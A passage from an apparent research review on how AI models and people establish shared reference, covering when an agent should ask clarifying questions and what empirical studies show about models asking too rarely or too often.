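One proposed explanation is that people shorten descriptions to save effort, while models are under no such pressure. This accounts well for the length of AI descriptions. Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 shortened theirs as soon as the instructions demanded it, and Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) obtained short shared descriptions by training models on both success and message cost (*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*). However, it doesn't account for the errors. With the humanlike prompt, messages in mixed pairs were as short as those in human pairs, but the mixed pairs still chose far more wrong tangrams.

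Another possibility is that people and models see the figures differently. Where a person sees a dancer, GPT-5 may see a diamond above two triangles, and neither can easily build on the other's description. Jones and colleagues favour this kind of explanation because pairs of people did well, as did pairs of GPT-5 copies, while mixed pairs did not. GPT-5.2's poor results with Gemini and Claude also fit this explanation. Prompting the model to use likenesses would not solve the problem if the model chose ones that people couldn't see.

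The basket results are harder to explain this way. Human matchers got 85% right in the first round with an AI director, at least as good as with a human one. If the person and the model had seen the baskets very differently, they should have had the most trouble then, before any feedback. Baskets have handles, colours and materials that both partners can name, whereas a tangram has to be interpreted. Differences in how people and models see shapes may therefore matter a great deal for tangrams but much less for ordinary objects like mugs.

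A model may also make mistakes because it misreads the pictures. To test this, Poelitz and colleagues replayed turns from the puzzle with written descriptions in place of the pictures of the board and pieces. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 53% to 66%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 72%. GPT-5.5 scored 67% with pictures and 70% with text, not a reliable difference. Poor vision therefore explains some of the older models' errors, but even with text, all three models placed about three pieces in ten, or more, wrongly.

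The remaining explanation is that models track the conversation poorly. This fits the forgotten rotation, the baskets described out of order and the director who said "got it" and then made things worse. It also fits a finding in Jones and colleagues' tangram data. In most kinds of pair, directors stuck more closely to a description of a figure if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 did not do this when it was describing for a person.

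But the same model tracked 50 rounds well enough to reach 99% accuracy with a copy of itself. With the humanlike prompt, it stuck more closely to descriptions that had worked, but its accuracy with people remained low. So good tracking seems necessary but not sufficient. Tracking may also be harder with a person, who rewords descriptions, drops details and expects the partner to notice when a name has changed.

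Failures of tracking are the most plausible cause of the errors with the baskets, where accuracy began high and then fell. Mixed pairs did badly with the tangrams from the start, probably more because they saw the figures differently. It is unclear how much of the basket result would remain in a better setup. The second basket study kept the earlier images and changed the instructions, but it included no people, and GPT-5.5 has only replayed people's recorded instructions in the puzzle. So the sharpest drop in any of these experiments, when GPT-5.2 directed a person, comes from a model that no longer had access to the images from earlier rounds and had been told that the baskets were different.

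## When should an agent ask what is meant, and what should it ask?

GPT-5.2 asked for needless confirmation in the basket game, while GPT-4.1 missed chances to ask about a board it couldn't see. An agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth its partner's time.

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) treats whether to ask as a decision based on probabilities. A prototype receptionist program for Microsoft's offices estimated how likely it was to have understood a visitor, then chose the response with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). When a visitor asked for Fred Smith, the speech recogniser garbled the end of the request, but the goal was clear enough for the program to offer to call him. When a more rambling request came out badly garbled, the most likely goal had a probability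 of only about one half, so the program asked the visitor to repeat the request.

### When a question is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for Dana's robot. Suppose its best candidate has a probability p of being the mug she means. Fetching the right mug gains G, fetching the wrong one loses L, and a question costs c in Dana's time and patience. If one question is sure to settle the matter, the robot's two options are worth:

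- Acting now: pG − (1 − p)L
- Asking first: G − c

Asking is better when G − c is greater than pG − (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms gives:

(1 − p)(G + L) > c

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the sum of the loss it causes and the gain the robot misses.

With G = L = 1 and c = 0.1, the robot should ask when it is less than 95% sure (1 − p > 0.05). *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses these values in a reference game built from shopping dialogues. If two items are equally likely, a question that separates them is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, ten times the penalty for asking. But 1,701 of the 2,483 test cases need no question, so an agent that always asked would waste most of its first questions.

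A mistake with Dana's tablets is much worse. With L = 20, the robot should ask when 1 − p is above 0.1 ÷ 21, which means whenever it is less than about 99.5% sure. A robot that is 97% sure should therefore fetch the mug but ask about the tablets.

This is why a fixed confidence threshold works badly. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had models play a guessing game in which naming the right animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing the right disease 10. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best confidence threshold tested was 0.9 when the penalty per question was 0.01, and 0.5 when it was 0.1.

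### Questions that only narrow the field

Often an answer leaves several candidates. If p′ is the robot's average chance of picking correctly after the answer, one more question is worth asking when:

(p′ − p)(G + L) > c

Suppose four mugs are equally likely to be the one a person means. Each is a different colour, and two have stripes. The robot could ask "Is it a striped one?", which splits the mugs two and two, or "Is it the red one?", which splits them one and three.

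| | Two and two | One and three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking correctly after one answer | 1/2 | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 |
| Average number of yes-or-no questions to find the mug | 2 | 1 + 3/4 × 5/3 = 2.25 |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |

The 5/3 is the average number of further questions when three mugs remain, because one is enough a third of the time and the robot otherwise needs two. The two questions are equally good if the robot can ask only once, but the even split is better if it can keep asking, because it never leaves three mugs.

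Expected information gain measures this advantage. It is the entropy before a question minus the average entropy after the answer. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. It is 2 bits for four equally likely candidates, 1 bit for two and 0 for one. The even split always leaves 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. The uneven split leaves 0 bits a quarter of the time and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, otherwise. It leaves 1.19 bits on average, so it gains 0.81 bits.

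An open question can yield more information than either. "What colour is it?" has four possible answers here, so a single answer provides the full 2 bits and settles what is meant.

Looking only one question ahead can also mislead the robot. Suppose G = L = 1 and each question lowers the robot's score by 0.6. The striped question raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2, which adds only 0.5 to the expected score, so the robot would guess instead of asking. Guessing scores −0.5 on average, while asking two questions and fetching the right mug scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The first question is worthwhile only because it makes the second one so useful. Paek and Horvitz note that an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of observations, so systems usually choose just the best next one.

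### Information that would not change the choice

Information gain treats all uncertainty alike, even when some of it doesn't matter. Suppose a medicine cabinet holds two brands of the same drug, each in 5 mg and 50 mg boxes. Asking about either the brand or the strength gains 1 bit, but if the brands are interchangeable, only asking about the strength can prevent harm.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when they need to arrive might. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on this by setting up each task as an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the agent's plan could be if a particular fact stayed hidden. Some hidden facts wouldn't change the plan,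 so a good agent doesn't ask about them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches to asking clarifying questions when a factual question is ambiguous. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as a method that estimated the value of each question, but their answers were only about as accurate. All of the users were simulated.

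### Robots that choose their questions

Robots have chosen questions in this way for over a decade. In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012), a robot estimates how uncertain it is about each phrase in a command and asks about the most uncertain one. If Dana says "put the mug on the tray" and there are three mugs but only one tray, the robot should ask about the mug.

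Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, began by studying what people ask. Twenty-two people each controlled a virtual robot that had to put away tools with invented names, such as "temporal emitter". They needed an average of 1.72 questions to work out which tool an instruction meant. Half of the messages they typed were open questions, and only 15% were yes-or-no questions. They asked about colour more often than any other feature, although only half of the tool types varied in colour.

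The researchers then built a model that ranked features by entropy, ignoring any that couldn't separate the objects. It needed 1.75 questions in the same environment, compared with 2.75 for a baseline that asked about unknown features at random. In generated environments where the objects differed in only three features, the model needed 1.80 questions and the baseline needed 5.09. The model's simulated partner knew every feature and always told the truth, which makes its task easier than a real robot's.

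A question can be informative in theory but hard for a person to answer. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Text and colour generally ranked high, while size came last in every category. Their system asks about the feature with the highest information gain and uses this ranking to break ties.

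In a test on 120 scenes, Gemini 3 Pro with this system found the right object after one answer in 88.5% of cases. The figure was 79.4% when the model wrote its own questions freely and 73.7% when it had to choose a single feature itself. The comparison doesn't show how much the ranking helped, because Terashima and colleagues didn't test information gain without it.

### Can the partner answer, and is the right object on the list?

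The people in that test saw the same picture as the robot. In Dana's kitchen, a question may concern something that only the robot can see. Suppose each of the four mugs has a different maker's name on the side facing the robot. Asking for the name would identify the mug if Dana could answer, raising the robot's chance of success by 0.75. But if she has only a 20% chance of remembering the name, the average improvement is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The question about stripes is better because it improves the chance by 0.25, as long as she can see the stripes. A robot that used ease of answering only to break ties would ask for the maker's name.

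The other danger is that the mug Dana means isn't among the robot's candidates. If the robot can see only one mug and assumes it must be the right one, p is 1 and the entropy is 0, so no rule based on either will lead it to ask. It needs an extra candidate, "something I can't see from here", with its own probability. If the cereal box could easily hide a mug, the robot might give this candidate 30%. It then can't be more than 70% sure of any visible mug, and should ask.

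The question should also allow for the possibility that the object is out of the agent's view. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a user who asked a robot for a box of digestive tablets that was outside the camera's view. One version of the robot asked about a visible box, and the user said yes. Another offered a choice between visible objects, and the user chose one. Both versions picked the wrong box. A third version named the boxes it could see and added that the digestive tablets weren't among them. When the user repeated the request, this version moved its camera and found the tablets.

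Some systems can't recover this way even if the user corrects them. The robot in *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) asks "Do you mean ...?" and accepts replies such as "no, the cup on the left". It then applies the new description to the candidates it has already found. If Dana's mug is behind the cereal box, a better description won't help until the robot looks there.

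### What an agent can do instead of asking

Moving its camera may save the robot from having to ask. Liu and Yang distinguish missing evidence, which the robot can get by looking, from an unstated preference, which only the user can supply. They tested a robot arm with a camera in nine tabletop scenes, with one trial of each method per scene:

| | Target in view but a detail missing (5 scenes) | Preference missing (2 scenes) | Target out of view (2 scenes) |
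|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the camera and asks if necessary | 5 correct, no questions | 2 correct, one question each | 2 correct, one question in all |
| Asks without moving the camera (two versions) | 5 correct, one question each | 2 correct, one or two questions each | None correct |
| Picks at once | 2 correct | No correct pick based on the preference | None correct |

When the target was in view, looking was no more accurate than asking. It saved the user a question, but in one scene the robot needed 16 new views to tell two volumes of a book apart. Looking also takes effort, and the same rule applies with that effort as c. If Dana is standing beside the shelf, one question may take less effort than 16 camera movements. *Take That for Me* (2025) combines the methods in a fixed order. Its system first tries to work out which object the user means, and asks only if that fails.

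The robot can also state its best guess, as in "The blue one by the window?" With four equally likely mugs, this is inefficient because it only separates one mug from the other three. But if the blue mug has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, naming it first takes 1.5 questions on average, while splitting the mugs into pairs still takes 2. Asking for confirmation is therefore most useful when the robot has a clear favourite but isn't sure enough to act.

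But the robot has to handle answers other than yes or no. In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, a robot asked whether the user meant the object with a colourful pattern. The user named the medicine instead, and the robot repeated the question. Huang and colleagues argue more generally that a question is useful only to the extent that the agent can act on the answer.

Pointing avoids the problem of whose left is meant. The 2018 robot points at each candidate while it asks, and a software agent could highlight an item on a shared screen. But pointing works only if the partner can see the object as well as the gesture. If the robot points at the green mug behind the toaster, Dana may think it means the toaster.

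Finally, the robot can begin a step that is easy to undo, such as reaching slowly for the blue mug. If Dana will always notice a mistake, and correcting it reduces the value of the outcome by r, starting now is worth G − (1 − p)r on average. Asking first is better only when (1 − p)r is greater than c. With r = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the robot should start as soon as it is more than 50% sure, instead of waiting until it is 95% sure.

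Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their method adapted in this way. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, letting simulated users correct a wrong answer reduced the total number of questions and corrections their method needed, but increased it for every other method.

Such a step is much riskier if the partner may miss the mistake. Suppose the robot is 90% sure and Dana overlooks one mistake in ten. With the same r, the expected loss from starting now is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.04 for the mug, which is less than the loss from asking a question. For the tablets it is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 21) = 0.23, so the robot should ask. The true rate of missed mistakes may be higher than one in ten, since people who saw only GPT-4.1's messages in the puzzle would have missed most of its mistakes.

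### When the numbers are wrong

The rule depends on p, and a model's confidence may not match how often it is right. If the robot reports 97% but is right only 85% of the time, it will fetch the mug without asking, although the expected loss is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 if it doesn't ask and 0.1 if it does. The problem is worse for the tablets, where the robot has to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Dong and colleagues found that the confidence of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched their accuracy reasonably well when guessing animals but less well when diagnosing diseases, where mistakes mattered most.

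The method for estimating a question's value still matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it could ask too many questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played the guessing game with a penalty of 0.2 per question, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0.

Answers can be wrong as well. Suppose the robot always does what the answer indicates, and this leads to the wrong object with probability e. Asking is then worthwhile only when:

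(1 − p − e)(G + L) > c

Terashima and colleagues chose scenes in which one suitable question could settle what was meant, but even their best system failed in 11.5% of cases after getting an answer. If the robot fails that often (e = 0.115), it should ask about the mug only when it is less than 83.5% sure, rather than less than 95%.

For the tablets, the formula gives 88%, but even a robot that is 90% sure shouldn't go ahead yet. Acting would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 and asking about −1.5, so it would be better to fetch nothing until the robot has read the label and Dana has confirmed the strength. The robot should also compare her answer with what it can see, and check again if the answer contradicts the label.

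Most of these studies avoid the problem by using truthful simulated partners or leaving out cases where what the user says conflicts with what the camera shows. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did test their method with an inattentive simulated user, and it still worked, but they have not yet tested it with people.

Questions that are each worth asking can become a burden together. At the 95% threshold, Dana answers 20 questions about mugs for each mistake she avoids, and at the threshold for the tablets she answers 210. After many questions in a row where the answer was yes, she may start to say yes without looking, which makes her answers less reliable when they matter most. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. A better model would assign a larger penalty to the tenth interruption of the morning than to the first.

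Asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce better results. In simulated household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it could draw on examples of other users. That was about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked, and the method needed far fewer questions.

Dana bears most of the burden of a question, so she should decide how much weight the agent gives it. Paek and Horvitz suggest measuring such values through experiments or by asking users directly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set a word budget. Messages within the budget carry no penalty, but the penalty rises beyond it and reaches 1 at twice the budget. Dong and colleagues add that users should be able to decline a question.

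The robot can still take the stakes into account when Dana sets c, the penalty for asking a question. Suppose she is busy and raises c from 0.1 to 1. The robot should then ask about a mug only when it is less than 50% sure, but it should still ask about the tablets whenever it is less than about 95% sure.

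## Do current models notice when a reference is not yet shared, and do they ask?

An agent can apply a rule about when to ask only if it can tell that a reference is unsettled. Suppose Dana asks a robot for "the mug with the logo", and the robot, which has two such mugs in view, brings her one without asking which she means. It may have registered only one of them, or registered both and picked one anyway. Dana sees the same behaviour either way, but the robot needs to get better at noticing if it missed a mug, and to start acting on what it notices if it registered both.

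### What each person took the words to mean

To test whether a model notices that a reference is not yet shared, researchers need conversations in which they know what each person meant by every phrase. The HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 conversations published in 1991, comes close. One person, the giver, describes a route marked on their map so that the other, the follower, can draw it on their own. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps differ on purpose.

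Most collections of this kind give each referring expression a single correct referent, which hides any misunderstanding. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) records both the landmark the speaker meant and the one the listener thought the speaker meant. GPT-5 labelled 13,077 expressions using the transcripts and the landmarks on both maps. A person checked 504 of them and found at least one error in 5.6%.

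An expression is aligned (72.1%) if both people have the same landmark in mind. It is pending (26.0%) if the listener has not yet linked it to a landmark, perhaps because they can't find one or because the speaker is only asking whether the listener has one. It is misunderstood (1.8%, or 239 expressions) if the two have different landmarks in mind and both think they agree.

| How the maps differ | Example | Expressions | Misunderstood |
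|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | An abandoned cottage on both | 8,333 | 0.2% |
| Different names | "White water" on one, "rapids" on the other | 914 | 1.4% |
| Missing from one map | A nuclear test site on the giver's map only | 2,878 | 3.2% |
| Two on the giver's map, one on the follower's | Two parked vans and one | 956 | 12.0% |

Misunderstandings were by far most common when a phrase fitted one thing for one person and two for the other, as "the mug with the logo" does in Dana's kitchen. In one conversation, the giver's map had two vast meadows, and the follower's had only the upper one. When the giver mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower one, the follower asked "a vast meadow?" and the giver confirmed, so they had different meadows in mind. The follower then placed it just below the blacksmiths, which fits the upper meadow. The giver went along with this, and for a while they agreed.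 Later the giver mentioned a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and the follower couldn't find it.

The misunderstood cases are also the least certain, because they make up a smaller share of the data than mislabelled expressions do. GPT-5 missed one misunderstanding that lasted nearly half a conversation, after the giver mistook the finish for the start. Li and colleagues think this happened partly because GPT-5 had information about both maps and overestimated how much each person knew.

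### Could be shared, or has been shared?

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) uses these labels to test whether models can tell when a reference is shared. A model read a conversation with one expression marked, was asked whether both people currently meant the same landmark by it, and answered yes or no. Most of the results come from Qwen3-VL-8B. Recall is the share of cases of each kind that the model classified correctly.

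| What the model had besides the conversation | Recall, aligned | Recall, not aligned | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.0% | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| The giver's map only | 87.9% | 43.6% | 79.1% |
| The follower's map only | 87.2% | 40.8% | 79.4% |
| A written list of the landmarks on each map | 75.6% | 53.3% | 67.5% |
| The same list and a description of the differences | 81.0% | 52.8% | 71.6% |
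| Two blank images | 22.0% | 91.0% | 18.4% |
| Maps from an unrelated conversation | 22.2% | 88.4% | 19.3% |

With both maps, the model recognised more of the shared references but fewer of the unshared ones. It mainly became more likely to answer yes. Its average recall across the two groups rose only from 63% to 67%, where guessing would score 50%.

Pictures alone don't have this effect, since the model answered no to almost everything when given blank images or unrelated maps. Written lists of landmarks worked much like the real maps, so the effect comes from the information about the landmarks, whatever form it takes. Li and colleagues conclude that the model confuses potential common ground with established common ground. A robot with this habit would see that the blue mug is visible to both partners and assume that they both mean that mug.

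The results with a single map suggest that the model may have an even simpler habit of answering yes whenever it finds a matching landmark on any map it has. With only the follower's map, it can't check whether the giver's map shows the same landmark. Yet it answered yes more often than it did with both maps, and it caught only 26% of the misunderstandings, compared with 46% with both.

With both maps, the model answered yes about as often as the references were aligned, so it is less clear that it overestimates common ground overall. The better evidence of overestimation comes from landmarks that had come up only once. Li and colleagues report that the model answered yes for 55% of these, although only 33% of the references were aligned. It therefore overestimated common ground where a question would help most. For landmarks with nine or more mentions, it answered yes slightly too rarely.

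In the results above, the model could read past the marked expression, where people often confirm or correct what they meant. An agent that has to decide immediately would not have that later text. When the conversation stopped at the line containing the expression, recall with both maps was 77% for aligned references and 50% for the others.

Li and colleagues limit their claim to "some" models because the effect varied. Adding the maps led four of the five models to answer yes more often, but only Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-2B came close to the true share of 72%. Gemma-3-12B still answered yes only 23% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-4B's share of yes answers fell from 37% to 23%. The two Gemma models were worse at reading landmark names off the maps, which may have weakened the effect. All five are small models that had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so the results may not carry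 over to larger ones.

### Losing the thread of a conversation

Like the Map Task test, *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) put models in the role of overhearing other people's conversations. It tested seven models on transcripts of recordings from 2001, in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of baskets and dogs over four rounds. Nobody had published the recordings, so the models could not have trained on them. Each model read a transcript and had to pick, from a set of 13 pictures, the ten that the director described.

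The students had matched every picture correctly. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got between 46% and 77% right, depending on the round and the pictures, and the open models never got more than 43% right. No model improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair. In Schober and Clark's tangram experiment, human overhearers' accuracy rose from about 80% to about 90%.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues varied the task for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Neither rewriting the transcripts in a more formal style nor giving the models the correct answers after each round made a reliable difference. But accuracy in the first round rose by 13 to 17 points in three of four comparisons when the models received one object's description at a time, and accuracy in the last round fell by 11 to 26 points when they received all four rounds at once. So the models could often match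 a description to a picture but lost track of the objects in a long conversation. An agent that doesn't know which object people are discussing is unlikely to notice when they disagree about it.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

A model that answers confidently may still be somewhat uncertain. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) describes a test in which questions about simple scenes of coloured shapes were edited to make them ambiguous. In a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, "What shape is the yellow metal object?" became "What shape is the metal object?" Uncertainty, measured by sampling several answers to the same question, rose more after these edits than after similar ones that left a single correct answer. This held for Gemma 4 12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

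In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect ambiguous questions from the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, the numbers the network computes as it processes a question and a picture. On the ClearVQA dataset, the classifier told ambiguous questions from clear ones 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without a special prompt, the model itself almost never asked for clarification on the ambiguous questions, even though its activations contained information about which questions were ambiguous.

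The classifier may partly detect vague wording, however, because a language model created ClearVQA's ambiguous questions by removing or blurring details in clear ones. A reference can also be uncertain when its wording is specific. For example, "the mug with the logo" is ambiguous if two mugs have logos.

Poelitz and colleagues separated these two causes in their puzzle task. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. As the instructions went from very specific to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. The models' stated uncertainty also rose, from the equivalent of choosing among about four equally likely pieces to about 16. But when the researchers kept the instruction the same and added look-alike pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the stated uncertainty barely changed.

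The models stayed confident in a single piece even when the board contained look-alikes. Their top choice differed between the board with only distinct pieces and the board with look-alikes on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike. They were almost as confident in the new choice as they had been in the old one. A robot that behaved this way would hesitate over "that thing over there" but hand Dana the wrong logo mug without showing any doubt.

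A model's stated confidence can also match its accuracy on average without reliably showing which answers are wrong. GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 55%, and 53% of its placements were correct. But in randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one wrong placement, its confidence was higher for the correct one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### How often models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence on asking in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took three collections of conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write new versions of that person's turns. The model's versions contained 77.5% fewer grounding acts on average than the originals, and in two of the collections the model never asked for clarification.

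In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs of everyday ChatGPT and Bing Chat use with conversations in which a person played the assistant. In the chatbot logs, users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2% of theirs. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

The threefold difference in clarification is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares users with assistants. The people who played assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, about as often as the chatbots did. But their users had to correct a misunderstanding in 3% of turns, compared with 18% for users of the chatbots, so the chatbots had far more misunderstandings to prevent. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap.

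Users who corrected or rephrased something also tended to do so again on their next turn. In the ChatGPT logs, users had a 12% chance of starting with a correction or rephrasing, but after making one, they had a 30% chance of making another on the next turn. For Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but a difficult request could also cause both.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real opening requests, such as "I need to remove a heart". Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved correctly 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was. The researchers classified requests as needing a question partly by what users did after an older ChatGPT model replied, so a better reply might sometimes have made the question unnecessary.

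These studies count every kind of clarification, including asking whether a user wants a story or a plan for one. *RAcQUEt* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) tested reference alone, with questions such as "What color is the bus?" about photographs with several buses. In 91% of their answers, people either asked which object was meant or described more than one. GPT-4o did so in 43% of cases, the most of any model tested, and when models did so, they described several objects rather than asking. Some answers at least specified which bus they described, as in "The bus in the middle is blue" rather than "The bus is red", so the partner could object if they meant a different one.

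When GPT-4o and two open models committed to a single object, they chose the largest or most central one about 77% of the time, compared with roughly half for a random choice. Stereotypes also influenced the choice. Testoni and colleagues generated pictures of two people who differed in gender, ethnicity or disability. Asked what "the person" was wearing, GPT-4o described both people in all but one case. Asked about "the assertive person" or "the heroic person", it usually described only the one who fitted the stereotype. It could evidently detect both people, but it used the adjective to choose between them even though nothing in the picture supported the choice.

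### What happens when a model may ask

In most of these tests, nobody had told the model it could ask. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave three models explicit permission in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*. The models saw three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them. They had to choose a grid in the first run, but in the second they could ask a question if they were uncertain.

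| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when it had to choose | 53% | 77% | 91% |
| Asked about the easiest grids | 0% | 26% | 6% |
| Asked about the hardest grids | 0% | 24% | 17% |
| Correct in the first run on the items it later asked about | No questions | 78% | 71% |

GPT-5-mini asked more often about harder grids and about items it tended to get wrong. The smaller Qwen model never asked, though it was wrong almost half the time. The larger one asked often, but no more so on hard grids than on easy ones. On a bigger set of items, it was somewhat better at asking about those it found difficult. It had correctly answered 63% of the items it asked about, compared with 71% overall.

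Only 42% of the larger Qwen model's questions were relevant. Many were like "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", from which the speaker can't tell what was unclear. On average, the questions didn't help, even ignoring the effort of asking them. When a person answered them, the model's accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose slightly.

In the puzzle replays of Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Almost all the questions named the piece that was unclear. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the model in the original session had placed the wrong piece (22% compared with 11%). Newer models do not necessarily ask more. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these tests of whether models ask, asked less often than GPT-5 even though about a third of its placements were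 wrong.

An agent could also act first and admit its doubt, as in "I've placed the blue spiral, but I'm not sure it's the one you meant". Poelitz and colleagues tried this with people who couldn't see the board and had to decide whether to accept each placement:

| What the message contained | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
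| The same, with doubt added only to wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt added when the model's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

Expressions of doubt helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the answers, chose where to add them. When the model's own uncertainty determined where they went, people rejected many more correct placements and caught only a few more mistakes. This is a problem for any agent that is poor at noticing when a reference is not shared and tries to compensate by expressing more doubt.

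### Why models ask too little, and sometimes too much

The most common explanation for why models pick one candidate referent without asking is that developers train them on single replies. In preference training, a model learns from comparisons between two possible replies to the same message. A clarifying question does badly in these comparisons because the rater never sees the better answer it would have led to. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also attribute the habit to training that favours quick answers.

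Shaikh and colleagues found some direct support for this in their 2023 study. In a widely used set of preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. They then trained Mistral 7B on these data and tested it at ten points during training. As training went on, the model agreed less with people about where clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements belonged. In another family of models, preference training also reduced the number of these questions and acknowledgements, by 7% to 12% on average. These effects are much smaller than the 77.5% gap between GPT-3.5 and people, so preference training probably isn't the only cause.

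Models' written reasoning fits the same explanation. When Testoni and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its reasoning mentioned more than one possible object in 69% of cases, but its final answers rarely did. The model had evidently identified other candidates, then dropped them to give a single answer.

Models may also learn little about asking from the conversations in their training data. Li and colleagues cite Madureira and Schlangen's argument that a system trained on transcripts is an overhearer. If someone in a transcript asked "which van?", they were unsure because of what their own map showed. A model that learns to imitate the question doesn't have that map, so it may not learn to connect asking with its own uncertainty.

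Models can ask questions, though. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its turns in the emotional support conversations, well above the 28% for human supporters. The questions still often came at different points from people's questions. GPT-5.2's constant confirmations in the basket game were also excessive.

Riedler and colleagues measured how hard it is to make models respond to ambiguity without treating clear questions as ambiguous. They prompted three open models to ask for clarification or list the possible interpretations, and strengthened this tendency by adjusting the models' activations. The models then did so on 86% of ambiguous questions, but also on 66% of clear ones. When a classifier decided whether to strengthen or weaken the tendency, they did so on 74% of ambiguous questions and 17% of clear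 ones.

The remaining errors had different causes in the two datasets. When the models were supposed to list the possibilities, most errors occurred even though the classifier had judged the question correctly. When they were supposed to ask for clarification, the classifier had misjudged the question in 72% to 96% of the errors. In that setting, the models would gain more from better recognizing when a question needs clarification than from being pushed harder to ask.

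## What changes when the partners share a computer system and not a room?

Dana also has an agent at work, a program that runs commands on her company's servers. Their views differ even more than in the kitchen, though they have no left and right to confuse. Dana sees a chat window and perhaps a dashboard, and she remembers what she is trying to achieve. The agent sees files, logs and the output of its own commands, most of which she will never read.

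Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes this division in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each message from a person led to around ten actions by the agent. When such an agent reports back to Dana, it may have read several files she has never opened.

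### Two databases that both fit

Suppose Dana types "delete the old test database". The agent lists the databases and finds two that could fit, db-test-07 and db-test-12.

| Fact | Dana | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| db-test-07 dates from 2024 and db-test-12 from this June | Has forgotten the dates | Can look them up |
| A colleague's tests write to db-test-07 every night | Doesn't know | Can find this in the logs |
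| Dana made db-test-12 for a trial that is now over | Remembers | Can't tell, unless she wrote it down |
| Which one she means by "old" | Knows | Has to infer it or ask |

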